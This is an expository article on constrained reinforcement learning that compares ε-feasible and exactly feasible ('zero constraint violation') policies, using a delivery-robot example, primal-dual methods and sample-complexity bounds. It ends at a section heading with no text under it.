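# Zero Constraint Violation and Epsilon-Feasible Policies in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

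## Constrained decision problems and two kinds of feasibility

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, called a cost, and sets a limit on it. The cost might count a robot's collisions, a network's dropped messages, or a chatbot's harmful replies. The program should earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost within the limit.

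Researchers differ on how strictly the program must keep the limit. Many theorems guarantee only that a learned policy exceeds the limit by at most a small amount, ε. Others guarantee that it does not exceed the limit at all, which is usually called "zero constraint violation". This term covers several different guarantees, some of which still allow many collisions.

### The model

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the decision-maker picks an action. The state and action determine the reward for that step and the probability of each possible next state. ("Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions.) A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode, or run, is one pass from a starting state to a final step.

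Chance enters both through the world and through the policy, so one policy can collect different totals on different runs. The theory therefore works with expected totals. Let R(π) be the expected total reward of policy π over an episode, and C(π) its expected total cost. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is then the problem

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ b,

where the threshold b is the largest expected cumulative cost that the constraint allows.

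Most papers credit this framework to Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which is about a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The controller optimises one objective and keeps the others within set bounds. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had already solved a version with one limit on long-run average cost, with computer and communication systems in mind. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven ways of writing a safety constraint and describe the limit on expected total cost as one of the most popular. Part of its appeal is that cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so a weighted sum of the two behaves like an ordinary reward and the standard algorithms still work on it.

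### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and causes 0.30 collisions per run on average. The slow route earns 6 and causes 0.05. The operator limits average collisions per run to b = 0.10.

Always going fast incurs three times the allowed cost, while always going slow incurs only half of it. The robot can do better by choosing its speed at random before it sets off. If it goes fast with probability p, its expected cost is 0.05 + 0.25p and its expected reward is 6 + 4p. The expected cost reaches the limit of 0.10 at p = 0.2, where the expected reward is 6.8, the highest of any policy that stays within the limit.

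Other problems with one constraint can also need a coin. Beutler and Ross proved, for their long-run version and under a condition on which states the system can reach, that the best policy under one constraint either takes a fixed action in each state or chooses between two such fixed policies with a biased coin. Their policy flips the coin again at every step, but the robot makes only one decision, so for the robot this is the same as flipping once. Without a constraint, a policy with no randomness is always good enough.

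The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why replacing a constraint with a fixed penalty does not work in general. If the robot's penalty is 16 per collision, the fast route is worth 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 and the slow route 6 − 0.8 = 5.2, so every value of p is equally good and the robot has no reason to choose the right one, 0.2. With any smaller penalty the robot should always go fast, and with any larger one it should always go slow. The penalty of 16 is still informative, because it is the rate at which the robot can trade collisions for reward near the limit.

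According to the same post, however, it is hard to get people to accept randomised policies. If chance determines what a customer sees on a website or what a car does, someone will ask who is accountable for the outcome. But without randomising, the robot would have to take the slow route, for a reward of 6. In larger problems, even checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known fast method works for every case.

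### Two standards

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, set out two standards for a learned policy and called them "relaxed feasibility" and "strict feasibility". They wrote their constraint the other way up, as a quantity that must be at least b. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use the same pair with a cost that must be at most b. Write R* for the highest expected reward of any policy that keeps the original limit. Then:

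- An **ε-feasible policy** has C(π) ≤ b + ε.
- An **exactly feasible policy** has C(π) ≤ b.

Under both standards the policy must also be nearly optimal, with R(π) ≥ R* − ε. Without that requirement, the exact standard would often be trivial, because the robot could meet it by always driving slowly. Using one ε for both the reward and the cost is a convenience, and Vaswani and colleagues note that the two tolerances can differ. Some papers use one term for both conditions. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (2022) calls a policy "ε-optimal" when its reward shortfall and its constraint violations are each at most ε.

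With ε = 0.02, the robot may cause up to 0.12 collisions per run, so it can go fast with probability 0.28 and earn 7.12.

| Policy | Chance of fast route | Expected reward | Expected collisions per run | Expected collisions in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 6 | 0.05 | 500 |
| Best exactly feasible | 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| Best ε-feasible (ε = 0.02) | 0.28 | 7.12 | 0.12 | 1,200 |
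| Always fast | 1 | 10 | 0.30 | 3,000 |

The ε-feasible policy earns a reward of 7.12, which is more than R* = 6.8, because it goes over the original limit and R* is the best reward within that limit. To meet the relaxed standard, a learner needs a reward of at least 6.78 and a cost of at most 0.12, so any p between 0.195 and 0.28 will do. The exact standard has the same reward requirement but allows only values between 0.195 and 0.2, a range seventeen times narrower. This suggests one reason why exact feasibility can take more data.

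### Slack, and a clash of terms

A problem's difficulty depends a good deal on its slack, ζ, also called the Slater constant, which is the gap between b and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. The robot's lowest cost is 0.05, so ζ = 0.05. If the operator lowered b to 0.06, the slack would shrink to 0.01 and the robot could go fast on at most 4% of runs. At b = 0.05, the slack is zero and the robot must always take the slow route. Below that, no policy is feasible.

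*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs no slack when the constraint costs come from a fixed but unknown distribution. The total excess over T episodes grows at most like the square root of T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average excess per episode approaches zero. This is weaker than zero violation, since individual episodes may still exceed the limit.

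Slack is a property of the problem, and the margin an operator knows about may be much smaller. Zuo and Stradi (2026) distinguish the two in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. Their learner starts with a baseline policy, which is known in advance to satisfy the constraint with room to spare, and an upper bound on that policy's cost. If the robot's operator can guarantee only that the slow route causes at most 0.08 collisions per run, the known margin d is 0.02, although the slack is 0.05.

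"Strictly feasible" and "strict feasibility" can mean different things. Zuo and Stradi call their baseline a "strictly feasible policy", meaning that it satisfies the constraint with a margin. Vaswani and colleagues use "strict feasibility" to mean only that a policy does not exceed the constraint. The robot's best policy, with p = 0.2, has an expected cost of exactly 0.10, which leaves no margin, so it meets the standard of strict feasibility but is not a strictly feasible policy. The wording doesn't reliably distinguish the two meanings, because *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) uses "strict feasibility" to mean a positive margin. Using "exactly feasible" for the standard and "a policy with slack" for the margin avoids the confusion.

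### Learning from data, and returning a mixture

So far the robot's operator has known the collision rates. A learner has to estimate them from samples, and its estimates may be wrong. Suppose the robot tries the fast route 100 times and has 25 collisions instead of the expected 30, while its estimate for the slow route is correct. It then calculates that it can take the fast route with probability 0.25 and still meet the cost limit. The true expected cost of that policy is 0.1125, which exceeds the limit by 0.0125. This is within a tolerance of 0.02, so the policy is ε-feasible but not exactly feasible.

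More data makes such errors smaller and rarer, but a finite sample can always be unrepresentative by chance. The theorems therefore allow a failure probability δ, which is the chance, over the data used in learning, that the guarantee does not hold. Liu and colleagues prove both of their guarantees with probability 1 − δ. If δ = 0.05, up to one in twenty repetitions of the whole learning process may end with a policy that violates a constraint despite the "zero violation" guarantee, and the guarantee does not limit the size of the violation in those cases.

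This δ concerns the randomness of learning, not the chance of a collision on a given run. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the constraint limits a policy's average cost over the randomness of the environment, and the theorem holds with high probability over the randomness of learning. A policy that satisfies the constraint can still far exceed the limit on a single run.

The learner often returns a mixture policy, which draws one of several policies at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. The robot's coin toss is the simplest case. Liu and colleagues return a mixture of all the policies from their learning episodes because a mixture's expected cost is the average of its members' expected costs, weighted by their chances of being drawn. The mixture's excess cost is therefore at most the total excess over the K episodes divided by K, and its lost reward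 can be bounded the same way.

The individual policies in a feasible mixture need not satisfy the constraint. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) notes that the policy its method draws for an episode may not meet the threshold, and that the guarantee holds only when the random draw is treated as part of the policy. The robot's exactly feasible mixture takes the fast route on one run in five, and its expected cost on those runs is three times b.

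### A limit kept is not harm avoided

Over 10,000 runs, the robot's best exactly feasible policy causes 1,000 collisions on average. A paper would correctly report zero constraint violation for this policy, because the term means only that expected cost does not exceed b, a threshold someone chose. The tolerance of 0.02 adds 200 collisions, which is a real difference, but the threshold already allows the first 1,000.

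*SB-TRPO* (2025) gives this as a reason to reject positive thresholds wherever safety is critical. It argues that a threshold above zero permits some unsafe events and encodes an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk, when the real requirement is that the agent never enters an unsafe state. Setting b = 0 has the advantage of closing the gap between the average and the single run, because cost is never negative and so an expected cost of zero means zero cost on practically every run. But the robot cannot meet this threshold, since even its slow route causes 0.05 collisions. It would have to stay in the depot, which the problem does not allow. Where the job cannot be done without some risk, a positive b is hard to avoid, and it is reasonable to ask whoever sets it to justify the number.

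### Three separate questions

Guarantees that share the name "zero violation", or that sit close to it, can differ on three points.

1. **How much excess does the guarantee allow?** The answer is either none or some ε, and an ε means little until one sets it beside b. For the robot, 0.02 is a fifth of the whole allowance. In a task with a limit of 25 it would hardly register.

2. **When does the guarantee apply?** It may cover only the policy that comes out of learning, in which case the robot can crash as often as it likes while it gathers data. That is harmless in a simulator and expensive on a street. Or it may cover every policy tried along the way, as with Zuo and Stradi, whose learner keeps its expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "zero constraint violation" in this wider sense, for the policies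 that it executes as well as for the one that it returns. There is also a halfway position, a bound on total excess over learning, and here the bookkeeping matters. Suppose the robot goes fast for 100 episodes and then slow for 400. The early excess is 100 × 0.20 = 20 and the later saving is 400 × 0.05 = 20, so the signed total is zero. Stradi and colleagues also bound a stricter total that counts only the excesses, and by that measure the robot's violation is 20.

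3. **What does the limit bound, an average or every run?** *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a limit of 25. A policy has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, comfortably within the limit, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, takes the same gap as a reason for adding protection at each step while the machine runs. An almost-sure constraint closes the gap by applying to every run, except for a set of runs with total probability zero. The robot's threshold would make no sense as a limit of that kind. One collision already exceeds 0.10, so every run would have to be free of collisions, and not even the slow route manages that.

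People in this field differ on how much constraint violation to allow and whether violations during training matter. Someone who trains in a simulator may require zero violation from the final policy but not care about violations during training. An operator whose robot learns among pedestrians has to care about violations from the first episode, but may still accept a limit on the average.

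## The case for allowing a small violation

Many limits are budgets, such as the limit on average power use in a wireless sensor network, which Vaswani and colleagues use as their opening example. If the network uses 1% more power than planned, its batteries run out slightly sooner, but nothing breaks at the moment the average passes the limit. A designer might well accept the excess in return for a method that needs less data.

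Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, make the same case for industrial systems. They consider violations that are "undesirable yet they are not catastrophic", such as a machine that uses too much energy but still finishes its task. A small violation may even allow smoother or faster movement. The limit is also often a guess. A product manager may ask engineers to improve one metric without letting another drop by "approximately X%", where X is inaccurate or impossible to achieve. There is little reason to go to great lengths to satisfy an approximate limit exactly.

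Calian and colleagues go further than ε-feasibility, because their soft constraints penalize violations without limiting them. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests using soft constraints for exploration in simulation, limits that express preferences, and violations from which the system can recover, such as briefly going slightly too fast. It reserves hard constraints for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a car crash. The delivery robot is hard to classify because its collision count treats bumping into a bin the same as knocking over a pedestrian.

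Another argument is that operators can rarely check whether a policy is exactly feasible, because nobody knows its true cost. Suppose the robot has at most one collision per run. In 100 runs, a policy exactly at the limit of 0.10 causes 10 collisions on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and a policy at 0.12 causes 12 on average. An operator could not tell the two apart from 100 runs. Reducing the standard deviation of the measured rate to 0.01, half the difference between the policies, would take about 900 runs.

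The user also chooses ε, in the same units as the cost. An operator who accepts one extra collision per thousand runs sets ε = 0.001 and collects as much data as that precision requires.

In some problems, a tolerance also saves computation. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a much stricter limit, where the accumulated cost must stay within the budget at every step of every run. Finding even one policy that meets this limit can be computationally hard. If the cost may exceed the budget by a small ε, an efficient algorithm can find a policy whose expected reward is as high as the best under the original budget. This tolerance applies to every run, so it is much safer than a tolerance on the average cost.

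### The primal-dual method

Most of the theorems about ε-feasible policies rely on the primal-dual method, an algorithm that automatically searches for the right penalty on cost. For the robot, that penalty is 16 per collision. In larger problems, finding the penalty by hand is hard, and stating a limit is usually easier. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) points out that a penalty weight has no straightforward relation to the safety of the resulting policy, and that too large a weight can produce a policy that is safe only because it never does its job.

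The method combines the reward and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The problem can be treated as a game in which one player chooses π to maximize L and an opponent chooses λ to minimize it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. Otherwise, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to the reward. The first player's best choice is therefore the best policy within the limit. When mixtures of policies are allowed, it doesn't matter which player moves first, so an algorithm can adjust λ in an outer loop and solve for the policy in an inner loop.

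The steps are:

1. **Start** with λ = 0, so that cost carries no penalty.
2. **Update the policy.** Find the policy with the highest expected total of reward minus λ times cost. With λ fixed, any standard planner can do this.
3. **Update the multiplier.** Replace λ by λ + η(C(π) − b), where η is a step size. The penalty rises if the policy was over the limit and falls if it was under. If λ would leave the range from 0 to some cap U, set it to the nearer end.
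4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until there are T policies, and return the mixture that draws each of them with probability 1/T.

Vaswani and colleagues also round λ to a grid of values because their proof needs accurate cost estimates for every policy the method might produce. The grid leaves only finitely many penalties to consider.

In the robot example with known collision rates and η = 10, going fast is 0.20 over the limit, so it raises λ by 2. Going slow is 0.05 under, so it lowers λ by 0.5. Starting from λ = 0, the method picks the fast route eight times, until λ reaches 16 and the two routes tie. If ties go to the slow route, the method then repeats a cycle of one fast policy and four slow ones, which is the correct share, while λ moves between 15.5 and 17.5. But each policy in the sequence is either always fast or always slow, and λ keeps oscillating, so only the mixture of policies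 comes close to the right answer.

### What is left when the algorithm stops

The mixture still contains those first eight fast policies, and they pull its cost above the limit:

| Steps (T) | Fast policies | Expected collisions per run | Excess over 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| 100 | 27 | 0.1175 | 0.0175 |
| 1,000 | 207 | 0.10175 | 0.00175 |
| 10,000 | 2,007 | 0.100175 | 0.000175 |

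Each update adds η times the latest excess to the multiplier λ. As long as λ stays between 0 and U, its final value is η times the sum of all the excesses, and the mixture's average excess is λ/(ηT). λ has to reach about 16 before the penalty changes the robot's behaviour, and only violations can raise it. More steps reduce the effect of these early violations on the average but never eliminate it. A hundred steps are enough to bring the average excess within ε = 0.02.

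Starting λ well above 16 would make the early policies too cautious instead. That lowers reward, and it requires some idea of the right penalty, which the method is meant to find.

A bigger step size would also get λ to 16 with fewer violations, but then λ swings more widely around the right value. Vaswani and colleagues' proof has a term for each effect. Let G be the largest possible total cost. Leaving out the error from rounding λ, the mixture's reward falls short of the best by at most

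U²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

The first term comes from starting at the wrong penalty and the second from taking large steps. Setting η = U/(G√T) makes them equal, and the bound becomes UG/√T. The bound on the excess cost is the same quantity divided by U − λ*, where λ* is the ideal penalty, so the cap U has to be higher than λ*. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the guaranteed excess takes four times as many steps. The robot does better than these bounds because its problem is so small.

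Someone who accepts ε-feasibility can simply stop once the residue is small enough. Someone who doesn't has to aim below b from the start.

### How much data a learner needs

So far the method has used the true costs. Vaswani and colleagues give it a simulator instead. The learner can pick any state and action and draw a random next state, as often as it likes, and it runs the primal-dual method on the probabilities it has estimated. They prove that the learner can find an ε-feasible, nearly optimal policy with about

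SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, apart from constants and logarithms. S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly future rewards and costs lose weight: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to about ten. The failure probability δ enters only through a factor log(1/δ), so a much smaller chance of failure costs little extra.

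With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a billion samples. Halving ε makes it four billion. In the worst case, a learner needs about as many samples even without a constraint. Earlier work on the constrained problem had a bound that grew with S² instead of S. Vaswani and colleagues removed the extra factor of S, so a constraint that allows a small violation does not increase the amount of data needed, up to logarithmic factors.

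The proof divides the tolerance among three sources of error. In the robot's case, with ε = 0.02, it goes like this:

- The planner works with a threshold loosened by 3ε/8, which is 0.1075 instead of 0.10.
- Stopping the primal-dual method early may add ε/4, or 0.005.
- Errors in the estimated cost may add another 3ε/8, or 0.0075.

The total is 0.12, exactly b + ε. Loosening the threshold uses up some of the tolerance in advance, but it makes the planner less likely to reject the best policy. That policy usually sits right at the limit, so a small estimation error could make it appear to be over, and a planner that held to 0.10 might reject it. The looser threshold also gives the planner some slack even when the original problem has none, which keeps the ideal penalty from growing without bound. As a result, the original problem's slack ζ does not appear in the sample bound.

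The number of primal-dual steps in this proof grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε requires sixteen times as many rounds of planning. The extra rounds take more computation but need no new data.

A simulator that can start anywhere is a strong assumption. A robot on a street has to leave from the depot and travel to wherever it needs data. Liu and colleagues extended the result to this online setting in 2026. Their learner needs about

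SAH³/ε²

episodes, where H is the number of steps in an episode. This again matches the lower bound for learning without a constraint. The two formulas count different things, because an episode contains H samples and Liu and colleagues also let the transition probabilities change from one step of the episode to the next.

The algorithm encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions and subtracting one from their estimated cost. It also loosens the threshold to b + ε/2. Over K episodes, the total excess over b is at most about √(SAH³K) from learning, plus Kε/2 from the looser threshold and a small residue from the primal-dual steps. Dividing by K gives the excess of the final mixture, about √(SAH³/K) + ε/2. This falls to ε once K is a few times SAH³/ε², which gives the bound. The learner may well break the limit during learning, since it underestimates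 the cost of actions it has not yet tried.

The result does not seem to depend on one set-up. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study limits on long-run averages, the natural form for the sensor network's power budget. Under a condition on how much outcomes vary, they too find that the data needed for an ε-feasible policy grows as SA/ε², multiplied by a measure of how slowly the system settles, and does not grow with any power of 1/ζ. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) obtains the simulator bound for finite problems as a special case of a more general theorem. In all four papers, the exact standard has a higher bound, which rises as the slack shrinks.

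### Zero tolerance in a deep-learning experiment

These theorems have little bearing on neural networks, where the evidence comes from experiments. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) tests several tolerances on CarGoal1, a benchmark task in which a simulated car has to reach goals without touching hazards. Its constraint counts only the part of a run's cost that exceeds the budget and requires the average of that part to be zero, so a run under budget cannot make up for one over budget. At a budget of 0, all cost is excess, so the tolerance applies directly to expected cost.

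The multiplier update is much like step 3, adding η times the difference between the average excess and ε. The excess over the budget is never negative, so with ε = 0 the multiplier can never fall. The delivery robot did not have this problem, because its slow route was under the limit and brought λ back down. The car is likely to exceed the budget early in training, before it can drive well, and the penalty from that period stays in force after its driving has improved, which makes the policy too cautious. With a positive ε, the multiplier falls a little whenever the measured excess is below ε, so the penalty can ease as the driving improves.

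The table gives the average return (total reward) and cost over five training runs for each tolerance:

| Budget | ε = 0: return, cost | ε = 0.000001: return, cost | ε = 0.0001: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3, 0.8 | 26.2, 1.5 | 28.4, 1.8 |
| 5 | 26.8, 1.1 | 30.1, 2.2 | 31.2, 2.5 |
| 15 | 31.7, 4.7 | 32.2, 6.4 | 33.0, 7.1 |
| 25 | 32.8, 10.0 | 33.3, 11.0 | 33.9, 11.5 |

At a budget of 0, the larger tolerance more than doubled both the return, from 13.3 to 28.4, and the cost, from 0.8 to 1.8. The car incurred about 0.06 of cost per unit of return in both cases, so it drove farther but no more safely for the distance it covered. Someone who cared mainly about cost would prefer the run with zero tolerance. The gain in return shrank as the budget grew, to about 16% at a budget of 5 and only 3% to 4% at budgets of 15 and 25.

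The car also did not come close to meeting its constraint at a budget of 0. Its cost of 1.8 was 18,000 times the tolerance of 0.0001, so the small violation that the tolerance permits cannot explain the extra return. Moghimi and Ávila Pires attribute the extra return to the multiplier being able to fall. This result is a good reason to use a small tolerance inside this training algorithm, but it is much weaker evidence for accepting violations in the finished policy, and it comes from a single task.

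### An excess that recurs

The obvious objection to ε-feasibility is that a policy 0.02 over the limit stays over it in every episode for as long as it is in use. The robot's 200 extra collisions in 10,000 runs become 20,000 in a million. The excess from learning becomes negligible per episode over time, but a fixed ε does not. This is tolerable for a power budget, where the excess means a slightly larger bill, but harder to defend when the constraint limits injuries. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, describe bounds on total violation as the standard notion for budgets and long-run averages, but warn that such bounds do not make individual episodes safe during learning.

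Defenders of the tolerance can reply that the operator sets the threshold as well as ε. If the operator will accept a cost of at most 0.10, the learner can aim for 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, which keeps the true cost at or below 0.10 with probability 1 − δ. This works as long as some policy can meet the lower threshold, as the robot's slow route does.

Paternain and colleagues use a margin of this kind to turn a limit on an average into a guarantee about whole runs. Suppose a robot should stay inside a safe region for an entire run of 100 steps with probability 95%. That probability is hard to optimise directly, so they constrain the average share of steps that the robot spends in the region. They require a share of 99.95%, because 95% would allow five unsafe steps in every run. At 99.95%, the robot takes at most 0.05 unsafe steps per run on average, so the chance of any unsafe step in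 a run is at most 5%. Their theorem assumes that some policy can keep the whole run safe with probability 99.95%, which is a demanding assumption for a robot in a crowded street.

Vaswani and colleagues apply the same idea to expected cost. To meet the exact standard, they run the algorithm described above with a threshold stricter than b and with more data.

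## The case for exact satisfaction by the returned policy

The limit b comes from physics, a regulator or a customer, and sometimes it allows no tolerance. If a sensor runs on a solar panel and uses 1% more power on average than the panel supplies, its battery will eventually run flat, however large the battery is. Contracts and permits can be just as rigid. If the delivery robot's permit allows an average of 0.10 collisions per run, then an average of 0.12 is a breach, and the operator can't defend it by pointing to the tolerance ε = 0.02 that the engineer chose for the learning algorithm.

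On this view, the policy that the engineer hands over must be exactly feasible. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, say that healthcare and autonomous driving need this standard because violations there can be disastrous. Those are weaker examples than the solar panel, because a limit on average cost does not rule out individual disasters. Exact satisfaction matters most where the real-world limit is itself on an average.

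### Why more data is not enough

Suppose the robot has at most one collision per run. Its operator knows that the slow route causes 0.05 collisions per run but has to estimate the rate for the fast route, which is actually 0.30. Given an estimate f, a planner that targets the limit of exactly 0.10 takes the fast route with probability 0.05/(f − 0.05). The true cost stays within the limit only if this probability is at most 0.2, which requires f to be at least 0.30. The estimate falls below 0.30 about half the time, and the policy then violates the constraint.

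The chance of exceeding the limit stays near one half whether the estimate comes from a hundred runs or a million, although more data makes the excess smaller. A learner that must not exceed the limit therefore has to aim below it.

### Tightening, step by step

Tightening means solving the problem with the threshold b − Δ instead of b. Vaswani and colleagues do it as follows:

1. **Estimate the model.** Draw the same number of samples for every action in every state, and use them to estimate the transition probabilities.
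2. **Bound the estimation error.** Show that, with probability 1 − δ, the estimated cost of the returned policy is within 4Δ/5 of its true cost.
3. **Solve the stricter problem.** Run the primal-dual method on the estimated model with the threshold b − Δ. Run it for long enough that the mixture's estimated cost is at most b − Δ + Δ/5.
4. **Add the errors.** The true cost is at most b − Δ + Δ/5 + 4Δ/5 = b.

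With Δ = 0.01, the robot's planner uses a threshold of 0.09. Stopping the method early may add up to 0.002 and estimation error may add up to 0.008, so the true cost is at most 0.10.

Step 2 is difficult because the planner picks a policy whose estimates look good, so it tends to favour policies whose costs the sample understates. Standard error bounds don't cover this case, since they apply to a policy chosen before anyone sees the data. Vaswani and colleagues address this by adding a small random amount to each reward, so that with high probability one action in each state beats the others by a clear gap. Small changes in the estimates then leave the chosen policy unchanged. Together with rounding the penalties to a grid, this limits the planner's possible choices to a set small enough for the proof to bound the error for all of them at once.

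In the earlier example, the robot had 25 collisions in 100 fast runs and ended up with a true cost of 0.1125. With the same data and a threshold of 0.09, it goes fast with probability 0.04/(0.25 − 0.05) = 0.2, and its true cost is exactly the limit of 0.10. If it had 24 collisions or fewer, which has a chance of about 11%, it would still exceed the limit. A tightening of 0.01 is therefore too small for 100 runs if the operator wants δ = 0.05, which would take about 230 runs.

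Tightening replaces a small excess with a small chance of an excess, so δ is itself a tolerance. But reducing δ takes much less data than reducing ε. The robot needs about 1,900 runs to bring δ down to one in a million, roughly eight times as many as it needs for one in twenty. Reducing ε by the same factor of 50,000 would take 2.5 billion times as much data, because the data needed grows as 1/ε².

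### The price in reward

A stricter limit rules out some good policies. To bound the loss, let π* be the best policy within the original limit, and let π₀ be the policy with the lowest cost, b − ζ. Consider a mixture that follows π₀ with probability α and π* otherwise. Its expected cost is at most

(1 − α)b + α(b − ζ) = b − αζ.

Setting α = Δ/ζ makes this b − Δ, so the mixture meets the stricter limit. It earns α(R* − R(π₀)) less than π* does. The best policy under the stricter limit earns at least as much as this mixture, and so

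reward loss ≤ (Δ/ζ) × (R* − R(π₀)).

The argument needs Δ to be no larger than ζ, since α is a probability.

For the robot, Δ = 0.01 and ζ = 0.05, so the mixing share is 0.2. The robot follows its best policy with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the slow route, which reduces its overall chance of going fast from 0.2 to 0.16. Its reward falls from 6.8 to 6.64, and this loss of 0.16 equals Δ times the penalty of 16 per collision.

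A smaller Δ loses less reward but needs better estimates. The table gives the robot's reward when its estimates are correct, and the number of fast trial runs that keep the chance of exceeding the limit to about 5%:

| Tightening (Δ) | Chance of fast route | Expected reward | Loss | Trial runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 6.48 | 0.32 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 6.64 | 0.16 | 230 |
| 0.005 | 0.18 | 6.72 | 0.08 | 910 |
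| 0.0025 | 0.19 | 6.76 | 0.04 | 3,600 |

Each halving of the loss takes about four times as many runs.

The loss can also be larger than the table suggests, because the estimated collision rate can be too high. If the robot has 35 collisions in 100 fast runs, it goes fast with probability 0.133 and loses 0.27. Vaswani and colleagues allow for this by comparing the best policies at b + Δ and b − Δ, since the true best policy may appear to exceed the limit by as much as Δ. These thresholds differ by 2Δ, so their bound on the loss is 2Δ times the ideal penalty, or 0.32 for the robot.

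### The price in data

If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the loss from tightening is at most Δ/((1 − γ)ζ). Keeping this loss below ε requires a Δ of about ε(1 − γ)ζ. Vaswani and colleagues use one fortieth of this value in their proof.

The learner now has to estimate costs to within about Δ instead of ε. Putting Δ in place of ε in the sample bound for ε-feasible policies gives

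SA / ((1 − γ)³Δ²) ≈ SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²),

which is the bound that Vaswani and colleagues prove for exact feasibility, apart from constants and logarithms. It is larger than the bound for ε-feasibility by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²).

For γ = 0.99, this factor is 10,000/ζ². If each step's cost is between 0 and 1, the total cost and the slack are both at most 100. At ζ = 100 the factor is 1, so exact satisfaction needs no extra samples. At ζ = 10 the learner needs 100 times as many samples, and at ζ = 1 it needs 10,000 times as many.

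The proof tightens the constraint very little. With γ = 0.99, ζ = 10 and ε = 1, it lowers the threshold by 0.0025, when total cost can reach 100. The samples are needed to measure costs precisely enough for such a small margin to be safe. Planning also takes longer, because the number of primal-dual steps grows as 1/(ζ⁴ε²), so halving the slack ζ requires sixteen times as many steps.

### Why a better algorithm would not help

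Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same size. For γ close to 1 and small enough ε and δ, any algorithm that meets the exact standard needs about SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples on some problem.

They explain the idea with a choice between two actions. One earns H = 1/(1 − γ) and costs b + ζ, while the other earns nothing and costs b − ζ. The best policy picks each half the time, for a cost of b and a reward of H/2. Suppose the learner can't tell whether the lower-cost action costs b − ζ or slightly more, b − ζ + e. To be sure of staying within the limit b, it must assume the higher cost and choose that action with probability ζ/(2ζ − e), or about 1/2 + e/(4ζ). If the cost was actually b − ζ, the learner has given up about He/(4ζ) of reward unnecessarily.

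With H = 100, ζ = 1 and e = 0.1, the learner picks the lower-cost action 52.6% of the time and earns 47.4 instead of 50, so an uncertainty of 0.1 about cost reduces reward by 2.6. To keep the loss below ε, the learner must know the cost to within roughly ε(1 − γ)ζ, the same precision that tightening needs. A learner that may exceed the limit slightly can avoid this problem by picking each action half the time and accepting an excess of at most e/2.

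The full construction repeats this choice across many states. A tree leads to S states, each with a safe branch that gives no reward and a profitable branch whose cost is too high. In the basic version, no action in the profitable branches is better than the others, except at one extra reference state. Each of the SA variants makes a single action slightly less costly, which lets the best policy use that branch a little more often. An unconstrained learner could ignore this difference because its direct effect on reward is negligible, but the constrained learner has to sample every action often enough to detect it.

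This is a worst case, and the robot's problem is much easier. If the operator lowers b from 0.10 to 0.06, the slack falls from 0.05 to 0.01, but the reward at stake falls too. The best policy now earns 6.16, only 0.16 more than the slow route, so the reward lost per collision avoided is still 0.16/0.01 = 16. In the hard problems, the reward at stake stays near H/2 while the slack shrinks, so the reward lost per unit reduction in cost keeps rising.

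### Online learning, long-run averages and several limits

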